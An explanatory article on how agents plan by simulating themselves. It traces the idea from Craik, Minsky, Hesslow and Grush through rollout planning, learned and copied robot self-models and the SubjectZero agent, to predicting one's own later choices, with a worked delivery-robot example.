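# Planning by Self-Simulation: How an Agent Uses a Model of Itself to Choose Its Actions

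## Thinking as simulated action

An agent that plans by self-simulation has an internal model of itself and its surroundings. It tries out possible actions in the model, compares their results, and then acts. Someone who pictures a sofa going round the bend of a staircase before lifting it does roughly this. The idea began as an account of human and animal thought, and researchers in robotics, machine learning and decision theory have since built systems and proved theorems based on it.

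In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them towards some goal, such as an animal, a robot or a program. Its policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A world model is an internal model that predicts what happens next, given a state and an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, contrasts such models with video predictors, which continue a scene without taking an action as input. A video predictor averages over the actions in its data, so it is of limited use to an agent comparing two of its own possible actions. A world model need not copy the world in full, and a planner has to select which parts are worth simulating.

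The self-model is the part of the agent's model that represents the agent itself. When the agent plans, a simulated version of it, called the virtual agent, acts inside the world model. A rollout is one simulated run: a candidate action followed by the predicted states and later actions.

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach its charging dock and can go either through a narrow door or around by a wide corridor. Its self-model may cover some or all of five things. The first is its body, including its width and the position of its wheels. The second is its abilities, such as how straight it steers, which can't be inferred from its width. The third is its inner state, including its battery charge and how certain it is of its position. The fourth is its later choices, such as whether it would back out or push on if it were scraping against the door frame. The fifth is its attention, the selection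 of some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. For example, the self-model might predict whether the robot will be processing the image of the door frame or that of a person walking past when it reaches the door.

Technical treatments often leave most of this out. Zhu holds the agent's body fixed for simplicity, and notes that a model for several kinds of robot would need an extra variable for the body. Both the predictions and the policy would depend on that variable.

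### From Craik's small-scale model to Grush's emulator

The usual starting point is psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which broke thought into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from them to further symbols, and translates those back into events, as when a builder follows a design. Machines already did this. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it added up oscillations of different frequencies as the tide does, and so it gave the water level at a chosen place. For Craik, a model was any physical system that works the same way as the thing it imitates in the respects that matter at the moment.

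Craik argued that models are useful because they are cheaper than the real thing. Shipbuilders tested the design of the Queen Mary with a model in a tank because mistakes in a full-size liner are expensive, and he proposed that brains save effort in the same way. An organism whose brain held a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of "its own possible actions" could try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to situations before they arose. Including the organism's possible actions puts the agent in the model, though Craik did not explain how it gets there. He also warned that every working model is an analogy and will break down somewhere.

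Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considered the agent's place in its own model of the world in his 1965 conference paper *Matter, Mind and Models*. By his definition, an object A* is a model of A for an observer to the extent that the observer can use A* to answer questions about A. A person's model of the world, W*, contains a model of that person, M*. The person can use M* to answer a question such as how tall he is, but needs a model of M* to say what kind of thing he is.

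Minsky thought that M* has two loosely separated halves, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. He expected a highly intelligent creature to also have a special model of its own problem-solving. Planning means breaking a problem into parts and dividing effort among them, and a machine can do neither unless it represents its own goals and resources. He also saw no paradox in a machine that contains a complete description of itself. A program can store such a description and an interpreter, a routine that runs descriptions of programs, and use them to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. This is the purest form of a virtual agent, the same program run on imagined input. Minsky did see practical problems with this. Records pile up when the simulated program simulates itself in turn, and no machine can analyse each of its steps while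 taking it.

Craik and Minsky said little about how a brain would do any of this. The neurophysiologist Germund Hesslow offered an answer that needs only ordinary perception and movement. Thinking, according to Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, is simulated interaction with the environment, and the theory rests on three assumptions:

1. Simulation of behaviour. The areas of the frontal lobes that prepare a movement can become active much as they do before a real one, while the chain of activity stops short of the muscles.
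2. Simulation of perception. Other parts of the brain can set off activity in the sensory cortex that resembles the activity of actual seeing, hearing or feeling.
3. Anticipation. Through learned associations, a simulated action sets off the sensory activity that the real action would probably have produced.

Given the third assumption, a covert action produces a simulated perception of its result, which prompts the next covert action, and so on until something outside interrupts. This is the neural equivalent of a rollout. The steps can be coarse. Hesslow remarks that one can imagine going to Paris and immediately see the Eiffel Tower, without imagining packing or boarding.

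The evidence for the first two assumptions is good. In 1977, Ingvar and Philipsson found raised activity in the anterior frontal lobes both when people made hand movements and when they only imagined them, while the primary motor cortex became active only for the real movements. Hesslow also cites a patient with damage to both parietal lobes. When researchers asked the patient to imagine moving a hand, the hand moved, and the patient did not know it. Planning depends most on the third assumption, for which Hesslow concedes there is little direct evidence. He offers indirect evidence, such as an experiment in which people predicted how far a glass of water could tilt before it spilled, and did better when they imagined moving the glass themselves.

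The philosopher Rick Grush approached the same problem from control engineering. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002) centers on the emulator, a system that learns to mimic how the body responds to commands. It receives a copy of each motor command and predicts the sensations that will follow. During fast movements, this prediction stands in for real feedback, which arrives too late to guide the early part of the motion. To produce imagery, the brain suppresses the real command before it can act on the body and stops the senses from correcting the emulator. The copy of the command still drives the emulator, which generates mock sensations of a movement that never takes place. An agent with an emulator can run several motor plans through it and pick the one with the best predicted outcome.

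Grush's clearest example is a robot called Murphy, which Bartlett Mel built in the 1980s. Murphy had an arm with three joints and a camera that fed a grid of 64 by 64 units, and it had to reach a target without touching obstacles. At first it moved the real arm by trial and error, while the grid learned which image follows from a given image and command. After enough practice, Murphy could disconnect the arm and camera, move the image of its arm around on the grid, back up wherever the image met an obstacle, and continue until it found a clear path. Then it reconnected the arm and followed that path in one go.

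No component of Murphy's emulator corresponds to the arm. Grush points out that a pixel may belong to the hand at one moment and to an obstacle at the next. Murphy's self-model therefore consists in some patterns on the grid responding to commands as its arm does, not in a separate part that an engineer could unplug. Self-models in brains and neural networks are probably often like this too.

Grush argued, against a simpler account, that imagining a movement takes more than running the motor areas with their output blocked, because a plan to move is different from the sensations that result from carrying it out. Some people who have lost an arm feel a phantom arm that they cannot move, even though they can form the plan to move it. Grush's tentative explanation is that in many of these people the arm was paralysed before the amputation, so the emulator learned that commands have no effect.

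This objection mostly does not apply to Hesslow's version, because his third assumption already provides a learned route from action to sensation. He avoids the term "internal model" because he thinks it sounds more explanatory than it is, but he allows that his associations might explain how an internal model forms. The remaining dispute is about anatomy. Hesslow insists that the ordinary machinery of movement and perception does the simulating, and he rejects the idea of a separate system for it. For someone designing a planner, both accounts require a learned mapping from commands to their consequences that the agent can run without moving.

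### The planning loop

An agent with a world model and a self-model can choose an action as follows.

1. Propose a candidate action.
2. Simulate it. The virtual agent takes the action in the current state, the world model supplies the next state, the virtual agent acts again, and so on for a fixed number of steps.
3. Score the rollout by adding up the rewards along the way.
4. Repeat, several times for the same action if chance plays a part, and then for the other candidates.
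5. Carry out the candidate with the best average score.

In symbols, the agent chooses

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r(s_k,a_k)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

where

$$s_{k+1}\sim\hat p(\cdot\mid s_k,a_k)\quad\text{and}\quad a_k\sim\pi_b(\cdot\mid s_k)\ \text{ for } k\ge 1.$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, or its best estimate of it, and $a$ is the candidate action. The index $k$ counts simulated steps from 0 up to the horizon $H$, the length of the rollout. The reward $r(s_k,a_k)$ measures how good it is to take action $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and the sum of these rewards is the return. The world model $\hat p$ has a hat because it only approximates the real world, and $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The virtual agent is assumed to follow the base policy $\pi_b$ after the candidate action. The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all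 possible random outcomes, which in practice the agent estimates from a number of rollouts. The operator $\arg\max_a$ selects the action $a^{*}$ with the highest expected return.

The self-model contributes to both $\hat p$, which accounts for how the agent's body and abilities affect an action's outcome, and $\pi_b$, which represents the agent's later choices.

The term "base policy" comes from dynamic programming, a family of methods for solving decisions that unfold in stages. Bertsekas (2024) contrasts it with the "rollout policy", the behaviour that results when an agent looks ahead and assumes it will follow the base policy after that. The rollout policy never does worse than the base policy, from any state, so an agent can start with a mediocre base policy and still gain from simulating. This guarantee depends on the agent computing the consequences correctly, which an agent with a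 faulty model of itself does not do.

Some planners search over whole sequences of actions without using a base policy. In the version Zhu describes, the agent looks for the sequence that should bring it closest to its goal after $H$ steps, carries out only the first action, then takes a new observation and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Prediction errors build up over a rollout. Replanning limits the damage because the agent never commits to the later steps, but it does not help if the agent cannot undo the first action.

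### A robot, a narrow door and a steering error

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching the dock and loses 1 point per minute. The short route, through the narrow door, takes 3 minutes and is worth 10 − 3 = 7 points. The long route takes 6 minutes and is worth 4. A robot that simulates both routes with these figures takes the short one.

Now suppose that the robot does not steer perfectly. In 4 attempts out of 10 it drifts on its way through the door and jams, an outcome worth −10. The short route is then worth

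$$0.6\times 7-0.4\times 10=0.2$$

and the long route, still worth 4, wins easily. A little algebra gives the tipping point: the long route is better as soon as the chance of jamming exceeds 3/17, or about 18%.

The first robot's floor plan was correct, and so were its figures for the width of the door and its own width, but it lacked a fact about its own abilities. Whether a robot's world model includes such a fact depends on where the model comes from. If the robot learned the model from its own trips, the model will include the 0.4 probability of getting jammed after driving at the door, although nothing will mark that number as a fact about the robot. The number will be missing if engineers built the model from a floor plan or from recordings of a steadier machine.

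The number of rollouts also matters. A single rollout of the short route has a 60% chance of going smoothly and returning 7. So even a robot with a perfect self-model would choose the door more often than not if it ran only one rollout per route. If it ran ten rollouts of the short route and four jammed, it would get the correct average of 0.2.

The value of −10 also depends on an unstated assumption about the robot's later choices, namely that it will keep pushing until someone comes to free it. If it would back out, take the corridor and reach the dock after 10 minutes in all, a jam would be worth 10 − 10 = 0. The short route would then be worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, and the door would become the better choice. The building, the steering and the chance of a jam are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because the robot is predicted to act differently once it is stuck.

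### What habit can do without simulation

An agent may not need to simulate its actions to choose them well. A robot that has jammed in the door a dozen times could learn to turn left at the corridor, taking the same long route as the planner without simulating anything. Reflexes and learned habits produce a great deal of sensible behaviour in this way. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made this idea a research programme, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligence could arise from perceiving and acting alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that later systems have largely supported his view by handling many different tasks without an explicit world model.

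Simulation is worth the extra computation in situations the agent has never met. Suppose a builder widens the door, so that the chance of a jam falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The short route is now worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.3, which is more than the other route's 4. A planner that learns of the change alters one number and goes through the door on its next trip. A robot with a fixed habit keeps turning left and, because it never tries the door, doesn't find out that the short route is now better. Hesslow makes a similar point about people. He has never flown an aeroplane, but he has pulled levers and looked out of aeroplane windows, and he can combine such experiences to simulate flying one.

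Policies learned by copying demonstrations have the same weakness as the robot's habit. Zhu notes that such a policy trains on situations its teachers got into but has to act in situations its own mistakes have created. The errors can compound, and the policy has no explicit means of improving on its teachers. Simulation can also fail in new situations, because that is where a model is most likely to be wrong. The planner's answer for the widened door, for example, depends on the accuracy of its figure of 0.1.

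Habit and simulation are less distinct than the example suggests. An agent can run rollouts in advance, train a policy on them, and later act on that policy without simulating. Zhu lists this as a standard use of world models. An observer would see a habit, even though the agent learned it through simulation.

Richens and colleagues pressed the point further with a proof. They considered agents that pursue goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence, up to some number $n$, and that succeed at each goal with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable probability. For any such agent, they showed how to recover the probabilities by which the environment changes from the agent's policy alone. The method presents the agent with either-or goals. Which of the two it goes for carries information about which is the more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices pin down the probabilities.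 If $P$ is the true probability of some transition, the error of the recovered figure is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition has probability 0.4, like the robot's jam, and the agent has $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 0.10 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps and about 0.05 when it can handle 201. In a test on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

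This counts strongly against the view that a general agent could do without knowledge of how its world works, but much less against the doubt about simulation. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent needs no world model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action, so Brooks was right about pure reflexes. Their main proof also covers only environments that the agent can observe in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this restriction and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues also say explicitly that they show only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The delivery robot's policy could contain the 0.4 in this sense even if the robot has never run a rollout, and distinguishing such a robot from one that simulates requires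 behavioural tests designed for the purpose.

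## Building the agent's model of itself

A planner needs a virtual agent before it can run a rollout, and it can get one in three ways. Engineers can write a model of the robot's body. The robot can learn such a model from its own movements. Or the robot can run its existing control program on simulated sensor input, so that the virtual agent uses the same code as the real one.

The delivery robot drifts and jams in the narrow door 4 times out of 10. Whether a self-model predicts this depends on what causes the drift and how the model was built. If the robot's software corrects the steering too late, a body model written from the robot's dimensions will miss the problem, but a copy of the controller run in a simulated doorway will make the same late corrections and jam about as often as the real robot. If the cause is a worn wheel, the copy will miss it, because it will steer a simulated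 robot with perfect wheels straight through the door. A model learned from the robot's own trips covers both cases, but the robot has to jam repeatedly to learn it. Estimating a probability of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 24 attempts, of which about ten will end in a jam.

### Writing the body model down

A written model lists what engineers know about the robot, such as the length and mass of its parts and the range of its joints. A program called a physics engine uses this information to compute how the robot would move and collide with other objects. The robot can use the model from its first day, and engineers can read and correct it.

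The main drawback of a good simulator is the labour of making it, which Columbia Engineering calls arduous in its account of work by Hod Lipson's robotics group. A robot may also respond badly to events outside the range that its simulator covered, as Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* points out. Better physics doesn't always help. *URoboSim* (2020), which presents a simulator that executes a real robot's plans in a virtual world, attributes many failed predictions to unknown physical parameters rather than the simulation algorithm. For example, a robot about to pour pancake mix typically has no figure for the mix's viscosity.

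A written body model can be small and still be useful. ReaCog, a neural network that Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse described in 2017, controls a six-legged walker. Most of the time the walker relies on reflexes. When these lead it into trouble, such as a posture from which the next step would topple it, reaCog disconnects the motors and picks a movement that the reflexes would not produce in that situation. It sends the commands for this movement to an internal model of the body. If the movement solves the problem in the model, the walker carries it out. Otherwise, reaCog tries another.

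Murphy also disconnected its arm to plan, but reaCog has no separate planner. The modules that produce its reflexes also drive the body model, and the only addition is a small network that proposes movements outside their usual context. This design narrows the search, so reaCog can find new uses for movements it already has but cannot invent new ones.

A robot with a written model also needs a way to find out when the model is wrong. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes a robot that runs an internal simulator in step with its real perception and control. When the robot drives over a bump it did not see, the simulated robot keeps rolling over a flat floor, so the predicted motion-sensor and camera readings differ from the real ones. Either a bump in the floor or a bent wheel could cause this mismatch, so the paper proposes using the simulator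 again to test possible explanations and then building the best one into the robot's internal model.

### Learning the body from movement

The best-known robot that worked out the structure of its own body is a four-legged walker that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented in *Science* in 2006. It inferred this structure from the relation between its motor commands and its sensor readings. After each movement, it generated several self-models that fitted the readings so far. It then looked for a movement for which these models predicted different readings, because the actual readings would rule some of them out. After several rounds, it took the best model, searched in simulation for a way to walk forward, and carried out those movements with its real legs.

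When the researchers removed part of a leg, the walking robot revised its self-model and found a different gait, though no one had programmed a response to that change. Choosing informative movements matters here too, because the robot then needs fewer of them, and each one takes time and can do damage.

Lipson's group later replaced the jointed model with a visual one, which it published in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Evarts describes the work in *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself*. Given a set of joint angles and a point in space, the model predicts whether the robot's body occupies that point. A planner can use these predictions directly to keep an arm clear of obstacles. The group reported an error of about 1% of the robot's workspace. Lipson called the kind of self-awareness involved "trivial compared to that of humans".

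*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, describes a robot that needs even less equipment and learns from video of itself. According to Popular Science, the system consists of three neural networks, the first of which processes raw footage from a single camera. The robot could use the learned simulation to plan its motion accurately, detect abnormalities and recover from damage.

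Damage recovery is the strongest argument for learning a body model, because after an injury a hand-written model describes a body the robot no longer has. But a learned model needs new data before it can be updated, and until then the robot plans with a model of its old body. These models also cover only part of what a virtual agent needs. They predict where the limbs will be after a command, but something else has to supply the commands. A perfect visual model of a delivery robot's shape would not predict whether the robot will back out of the door frame or keep pushing.

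### Running the robot's own controller

A working robot often runs a dozen programs at once, for example to avoid obstacles, estimate its position and follow a path. Their combined behaviour can be hard to describe, which is a problem for classical planning. Classical planning searches a configuration space, a map of every arrangement the robot can be in and the moves between them. To draw that map, an engineer has to know what the robot will do in each arrangement.

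Vaughan and Zuluaga (2006), in *Use Your Illusion*, worked with a mobile robot that had no model of many of its internal processes, and so could not construct such a space in advance. The robot had to judge whether it could perform a task, and the method is meant mainly for tasks in which a failed attempt could mean what they call robot "death". They let the robot rehearse the task in a simulator. The simulator supplies sensor readings, the controller responds with motor commands, and the simulator computes the results and supplies the next readings. If the rehearsal ends badly, the robot gets negative feedback without risking anything. A minimal version of the system was effective in both simulation and real-world experiments.

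This works without a description of the controller because the planner only needs the outcome of the attempt. Given the same input and internal state, a controller produces the same output, whether the input comes from a laser scanner or a simulation of one. The rehearsal therefore includes the effects of the controller's delays, thresholds and programming errors, even those its engineers have never noticed. Everything outside the code still needs a model, namely the sensors, the motors and the terrain. If the controller has a memory, the rehearsal must also start from the memory's current contents.

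Domínguez, Schwendner and Kirchner, in *On-Board Simulator for Autonomy Enhancement in Robotic Space Missions*, describe a similar experiment in more detail. A robot has to visit seven positions in unexplored terrain. Its global planner assumes that it can travel in a straight line between any two of them, which is false. An internal simulator builds the terrain from an aerial image and runs the robot's whole navigation software on each path, in both directions, since a robot may manage a slope only one way. With $i$ and $j$ standing for two positions, the cost of the path from $i$ to $j$ is

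$$c_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the simulated trip succeeds}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The paths with finite cost form a graph, and the robot plans its tour on that graph.

Two robots went through this procedure on the same terrain. Asguard, which moves on a cross between wheels and legs, could reach every position but one from its starting point. Crex, which has six legs, could not reach that position or two others. Asguard got stuck in a dead-end corridor because its local planner could not find a way towards the goal, while Crex fell when it walked down from an obstacle that was too high. The global planner contained no information about either weakness. Both robots were simulated, however, so the experiment did not test whether a route that succeeds in rehearsal also succeeds on real ground.

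*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) tested the method on real machines. Six small robots shared an arena of 2.2 by 1 metres. One had to drive from end to end while the other five moved around as stand-ins for inattentive pedestrians. About twice a second, its internal simulator simulated each available action roughly ten seconds ahead, using simulated robots that ran the same code as the real ones. The robot then avoided actions that were predicted to bring another robot within 22 centimetres.

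| Average over 54 runs of each kind | Reflexes only | With internal simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot too close | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Duration of the run | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

Simulation may not account for all of the large gain in safety. The simulating robot received everyone's position from a motion-capture system. The robot with reflexes drove straight ahead and relied on infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres, well short of the 22 centimetres that counted as dangerous. It could not have avoided most of these encounters because it could not sense them coming. A fairer comparison would give the same position data to a robot that reacts without simulating.

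The experiment's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 rollouts of ten seconds each. The experimenters calibrated the simulated sensors until the virtual robots turned away from obstacles as the real ones did, but this also made virtual robots sometimes get stuck on walls. They got stuck in 10 to 20% of the runs that took place entirely in simulation. In the runs with real robots, noise in movement and measurement made the problem disappear.

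The copy was also incomplete, which mattered more for planning. The virtual robot ran the driving code but not the internal simulator, so it kept to one action for the whole rollout, while the real robot could choose a new action twice a second. The simulator could therefore reject an action as dangerous even though the real robot would have turned aside in time.

An agent can also use the copy of its controller to predict other agents of the same make. The simulating robot could predict its five neighbours because they were identical to it. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) uses the same idea for a form of storytelling. One robot tests an action in its internal model and converts it into speech instead of carrying it out. A second robot hears the speech and runs the action in its own internal model, as if it were one of its own possible actions. This depends on the two robots having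 the same machinery, so a robot among people would need a different model to predict them.

### What an agent can learn from a rehearsal

A robot that has rehearsed a route may forecast correctly without being able to state its grounds. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, explain how simulation can still produce knowledge in such cases. Their main example is a version of the tilting-glass task that Hesslow also cites. Two glasses of the same height are filled with water to the same level, but one is wide and the other thin. People often answer wrongly when asked which would spill first if both were tipped at the same rate. When they close their eyes and turn their hands as if holding the glasses, they often correctly answer that the wide one would.

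People can also work out the answer by reasoning. Suppose both glasses are 10 centimetres tall and half full. The water reaches the rim when its surface runs from the rim to the opposite corner of the base. That takes a tilt of 45 degrees if the glass is 10 centimetres wide, and about 63 degrees if it is 5 centimetres wide. Someone who reasons this way can point to their premises, unlike someone who turned their hands, who may not even be sure whether the answer came from the motor system or from visual imagination.

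Aronowitz and Lombrozo hold that a person can learn from a simulation without knowing which inputs or features of the process led to the output (the attribution question) or what justifies that output (the warrant question). They think inference requires at least an implicit grasp of both answers, so simulation is not a kind of inference. They also don't count it as observation, because an imagined golf swing only shows where the ball would go according to the golfer's current motor model. If real balls keep landing to the right of the imagined ones, the golfer can conclude that the model is biased to the left. Comparing two real swings or two imagined ones would not have revealed this bias.

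On their account, simulation gives one part of the mind information that it could not access before. They call this representational extraction. The Asguard robot's code, for example, always contained the limits of its local planner, but in a form that the global planner could not use. The rehearsals made those limits usable by representing them as missing paths in a graph. Someone who repeats a simulation, imagining the glasses nearly full and then nearly empty, also begins to learn what the answer depends on and when to trust it.

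Simulation can improve the model that produces it, as in Hallucinated Replay, a training method that Erik Talvitie published in 2014. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that one command will leave it in the middle of the doorway. The robot ends up to the left instead, and the next command drives it into the frame. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict this collision from the robot's real position. Hallucinated Replay also trains the model to predict it from the middle of the doorway, where the model had wrongly placed the robot. In a rollout the model has to continue from its own mistakes, and this trains it to recover from them. Aronowitz and Lombrozo report that the method succeeds in some settings where comparable methods struggle, though it is not better everywhere.

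They also say that an agent needs to simulate only if real trials are costly or risky (otherwise it could experiment) and some of its own representations are opaque to it (otherwise it could infer the answer). Vaughan and Zuluaga's robot meets both conditions. The line between simulation and inference is open to dispute, because it depends on a fairly demanding definition of inference and some philosophers use a looser one. Robot designers can leave that dispute aside, but they should take seriously the related warning that a single simulation is a fragile source of knowledge, especially early on, before the agent has checked its model against the world.

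### Explicit and implicit self-models

Systems that run a copied controller have an explicit self-model, in that an engineer can point to the file that holds the virtual agent. Murphy's self-model was implicit in how some patterns on a grid responded to commands. Neural networks trained on a task as a whole may also acquire implicit self-models without anyone intending it.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) gives a reason to expect an agent to form a model of itself. The agent is involved in all of its own actions and sensory inputs, so an internal code for itself would help it store its history more compactly, much as a diary is shorter when its writer can use the word "I". This argument leaves open whether a given network will learn such a code.

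Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, looked for a self-model in an agent they had trained to play and explore a video game. They trained probes, small classifiers that receive the agent's internal activations as input, to predict the agent's position in the game. The probes could do this, so the network had formed a rudimentary self-model as a by-product of its task. As with the world models of Richens and colleagues, the network may contain this information without using it to plan. Position is also only a small part of a self, and doesn't cover the agent's abilities or later choices.

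### SubjectZero, an agent with a vector for itself

*Towards Conscious RL Agents By Construction* (Nachkov, 2024) builds an explicit self-model into a neural network. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.) The paper's agent, SubjectZero, builds on MuZero, a 2020 program that plans with a learned model of its environment. SubjectZero adds a separate representation of the agent, which MuZero and similar systems lack. It plays Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and makes each decision in six stages.

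1. Feature extractor. A neural network turns the last few greyscale frames into a grid of features, which summarises what is on the screen and where.
2. Object locator. A small network estimates the coordinates of three objects from these features, along with its confidence that each is visible.
3. Object vectors. Each object has a learned list of numbers that stands for what it is. One vector represents the ball, one the opponent's paddle and one the agent's own paddle. They stay fixed after training. The agent combines each vector with the object's estimated location.
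4. Predicted inner state. Another network predicts a signal that stands for the body's reaction to events. It is −1 if the ball has got past the agent's paddle, 1 if it has got past the opponent's, and 0 otherwise. The agent adds the features behind this prediction to its own vector and to no other.
5. Attention block. The network compares the objects with every position on the grid and adds each object's information where it is relevant.
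6. Tree search. From the combined features, further networks predict the reward, the value of the situation, promising actions and the next state. A Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to explore many possible sequences of actions, and the agent then selects one action.

The attention block can be written as

$$f^{\text{comb}}_j=f_j+\sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_{ij}\,o_i$$

where $f_j$ holds the features at grid position $j$, and $o_i$ is the vector of object $i$ with its location and, for the agent, its inner state. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well object $i$ matches position $j$. If the match is good, the features there now carry the information that this is, say, the agent's own paddle.

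The tree search runs on these combined features, which the network that predicts the next state also produces for imagined future states. Nachkov trained the object locator to work on both these predicted features and those from real frames, so the agent can find the coordinates of its own paddle at any step of a rollout. In his examples, the imagined paddle stays still if the planned actions contain no movement and moves up the screen if they are all "up". MuZero can also simulate such sequences, but its imagined states are dense lists of numbers with no label for the agent.

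This readability helps anyone who wants to inspect a plan, but there is little evidence of other benefits. Nachkov tested the agent only on Pong, where it moves one paddle and tracks two other objects. For training, he took the true object positions from the game's memory and worked out by hand which bytes correspond to which pixels. A robot in a corridor has no such memory to read, and he acknowledges that more general settings need more sophisticated methods.

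The agent also never has to discover which paddle it controls. During training, each vector always receives the label of the same object, and the architecture adds the inner state to the vector that the designer reserved for the agent. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's walker had a harder problem, since it had to infer its structure from the effects of its own commands. The "inner state" also doesn't describe much of a body, because it depends only on where the ball is relative to the paddles. Nachkov deliberately made it very similar to the game's reward.

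Nachkov defines consciousness as the process of continuously associating an agent's sensory information with its virtual self. SubjectZero is designed to make this association, so it meets the definition regardless of how it plays Pong, and the Pong results don't test whether the definition is a good one. He also says that the agent does not have humanlike experiences.

The open question for planning is whether the self-vector improves play. Nachkov reports that the agent learns Pong effortlessly, but he doesn't compare its scores with MuZero's or include an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component and measure what changes. He mentions switching off the object locator or the inner-state features, but as a way to model altered states of consciousness. Measuring the agent's scores after the same removals would begin to answer the question. The comparison agent would also have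 to train on the same object positions from the game's memory, because those labels could improve play even in an agent with no vector for itself.

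## Predicting one's own later choices

A rollout longer than one step needs a rule for what the virtual agent does after the candidate action. The virtual agent can make the best available choice at every later step, as a full search over action sequences assumes. It can follow a fixed base policy, such as a rule of thumb that takes little computation. Or its base policy can be a prediction of what the real agent will do, including its bad habits. These assumptions can lead to different evaluations of the same first action. Economists and philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1950s.

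### Why one improved step is enough

The planning loop scores a candidate action by the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the base policy from then on. This score is the action's value under the base policy, written $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$. The value of the state is the average over the actions that the base policy might take there:

$$V^{\pi_b}(s)=\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi_b}(s,a).$$

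An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so

$$\max_a Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)\;\ge\;V^{\pi_b}(s).$$

An agent that picks the highest-valued action now and follows the base policy afterwards does at least as well as one that follows the base policy throughout.

Bertsekas describes a stronger guarantee, which covers an agent that picks the highest-valued action at every state and never reverts to the base policy. An agent that improves only its first action follows the base policy from the next state on. If it also picks the highest-valued action in that next state and reverts one step later, the same inequality shows that its expected return from there can't fall, whichever state it is, so its total can't fall either. This reasoning applies to each later step up to the horizon. By then the agent no longer uses the base policy at all, and no replacement has lowered its expected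 return. Textbooks call this result policy improvement. If no state offers an action better than the base policy's own, the base policy is already optimal.

The base policy does not have to predict the agent's later choices correctly, but the proof applies only if the agent keeps picking the highest-valued action at later states or actually follows the base policy.

The world model must also be accurate. If every estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon$, and $H$ choices can lose up to $2\varepsilon H$. Finally, successive choices must count rewards up to the same end point. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead scores each choice over a different period, so the inequalities for successive choices can no longer be combined.

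### A habit at the junction

Suppose a builder has closed the narrow door, so that the delivery robot has to take the long route, worth 4 points. Halfway along, a side corridor leads to a spare charger. Half the time the robot turns off there out of habit, which adds 5 minutes to the trip and reduces its value to −1. The route is then worth

$$0.5\times 4+0.5\times(-1)=1.5.$$

The robot can also recharge for 2 minutes before it leaves, in which case it always drives straight past the junction. This plan is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

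A planner that assumes it will make the best choice later compares 4 with 2, sets off at once, and earns 1.5 on average. If it instead predicts its habit, it compares 1.5 with 2, recharges first, and earns 2. If the chance of a detour is $p$, leaving at once is worth $4-5p$, so recharging first is better when $p$ exceeds 0.4.

The answer changes if the robot will replan at the junction. Driving on is worth 5 points more than the detour, so a robot that runs its planner there will always drive on. Leaving at once is then worth 4, and a planner that predicts the old habit wastes 2 minutes guarding against a detour the robot will not take. If the robot replans at the junction only with probability $q$, say because its processor is often busy, leaving at once is worth $4q+1.5(1-q)$, which is more than 2 when $q$ exceeds 0.2.

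A prediction of one's later choices therefore has to include one's later planning, and one way to do this is to repeat the improvement. Under the original policy, the robot leaves at once and often detours, which is worth 1.5. After one round of improvement, the robot recharges first, and it would now drive on if it ever reached the junction without having recharged. This new policy is worth 2. If the planner then uses it as the base policy for a second round, it predicts that it would drive on at the junction, and so finds that leaving at once is worth 4. The first round did no worse than the original policy, as guaranteed, but its plan was worth only half as much as the best one.

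### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Replanning does not prevent the detour if the robot's priorities change along the way. Suppose that on half of the trips without a recharge, a low-battery alarm sounds near the junction, and that while it sounds the robot gives charging 7 extra points. A 5-minute detour then scores 2 points better than driving on, so the robot takes it when it replans. The detour is a mistake under the scoring the robot used at the start, but not under the scoring it uses at the junction.

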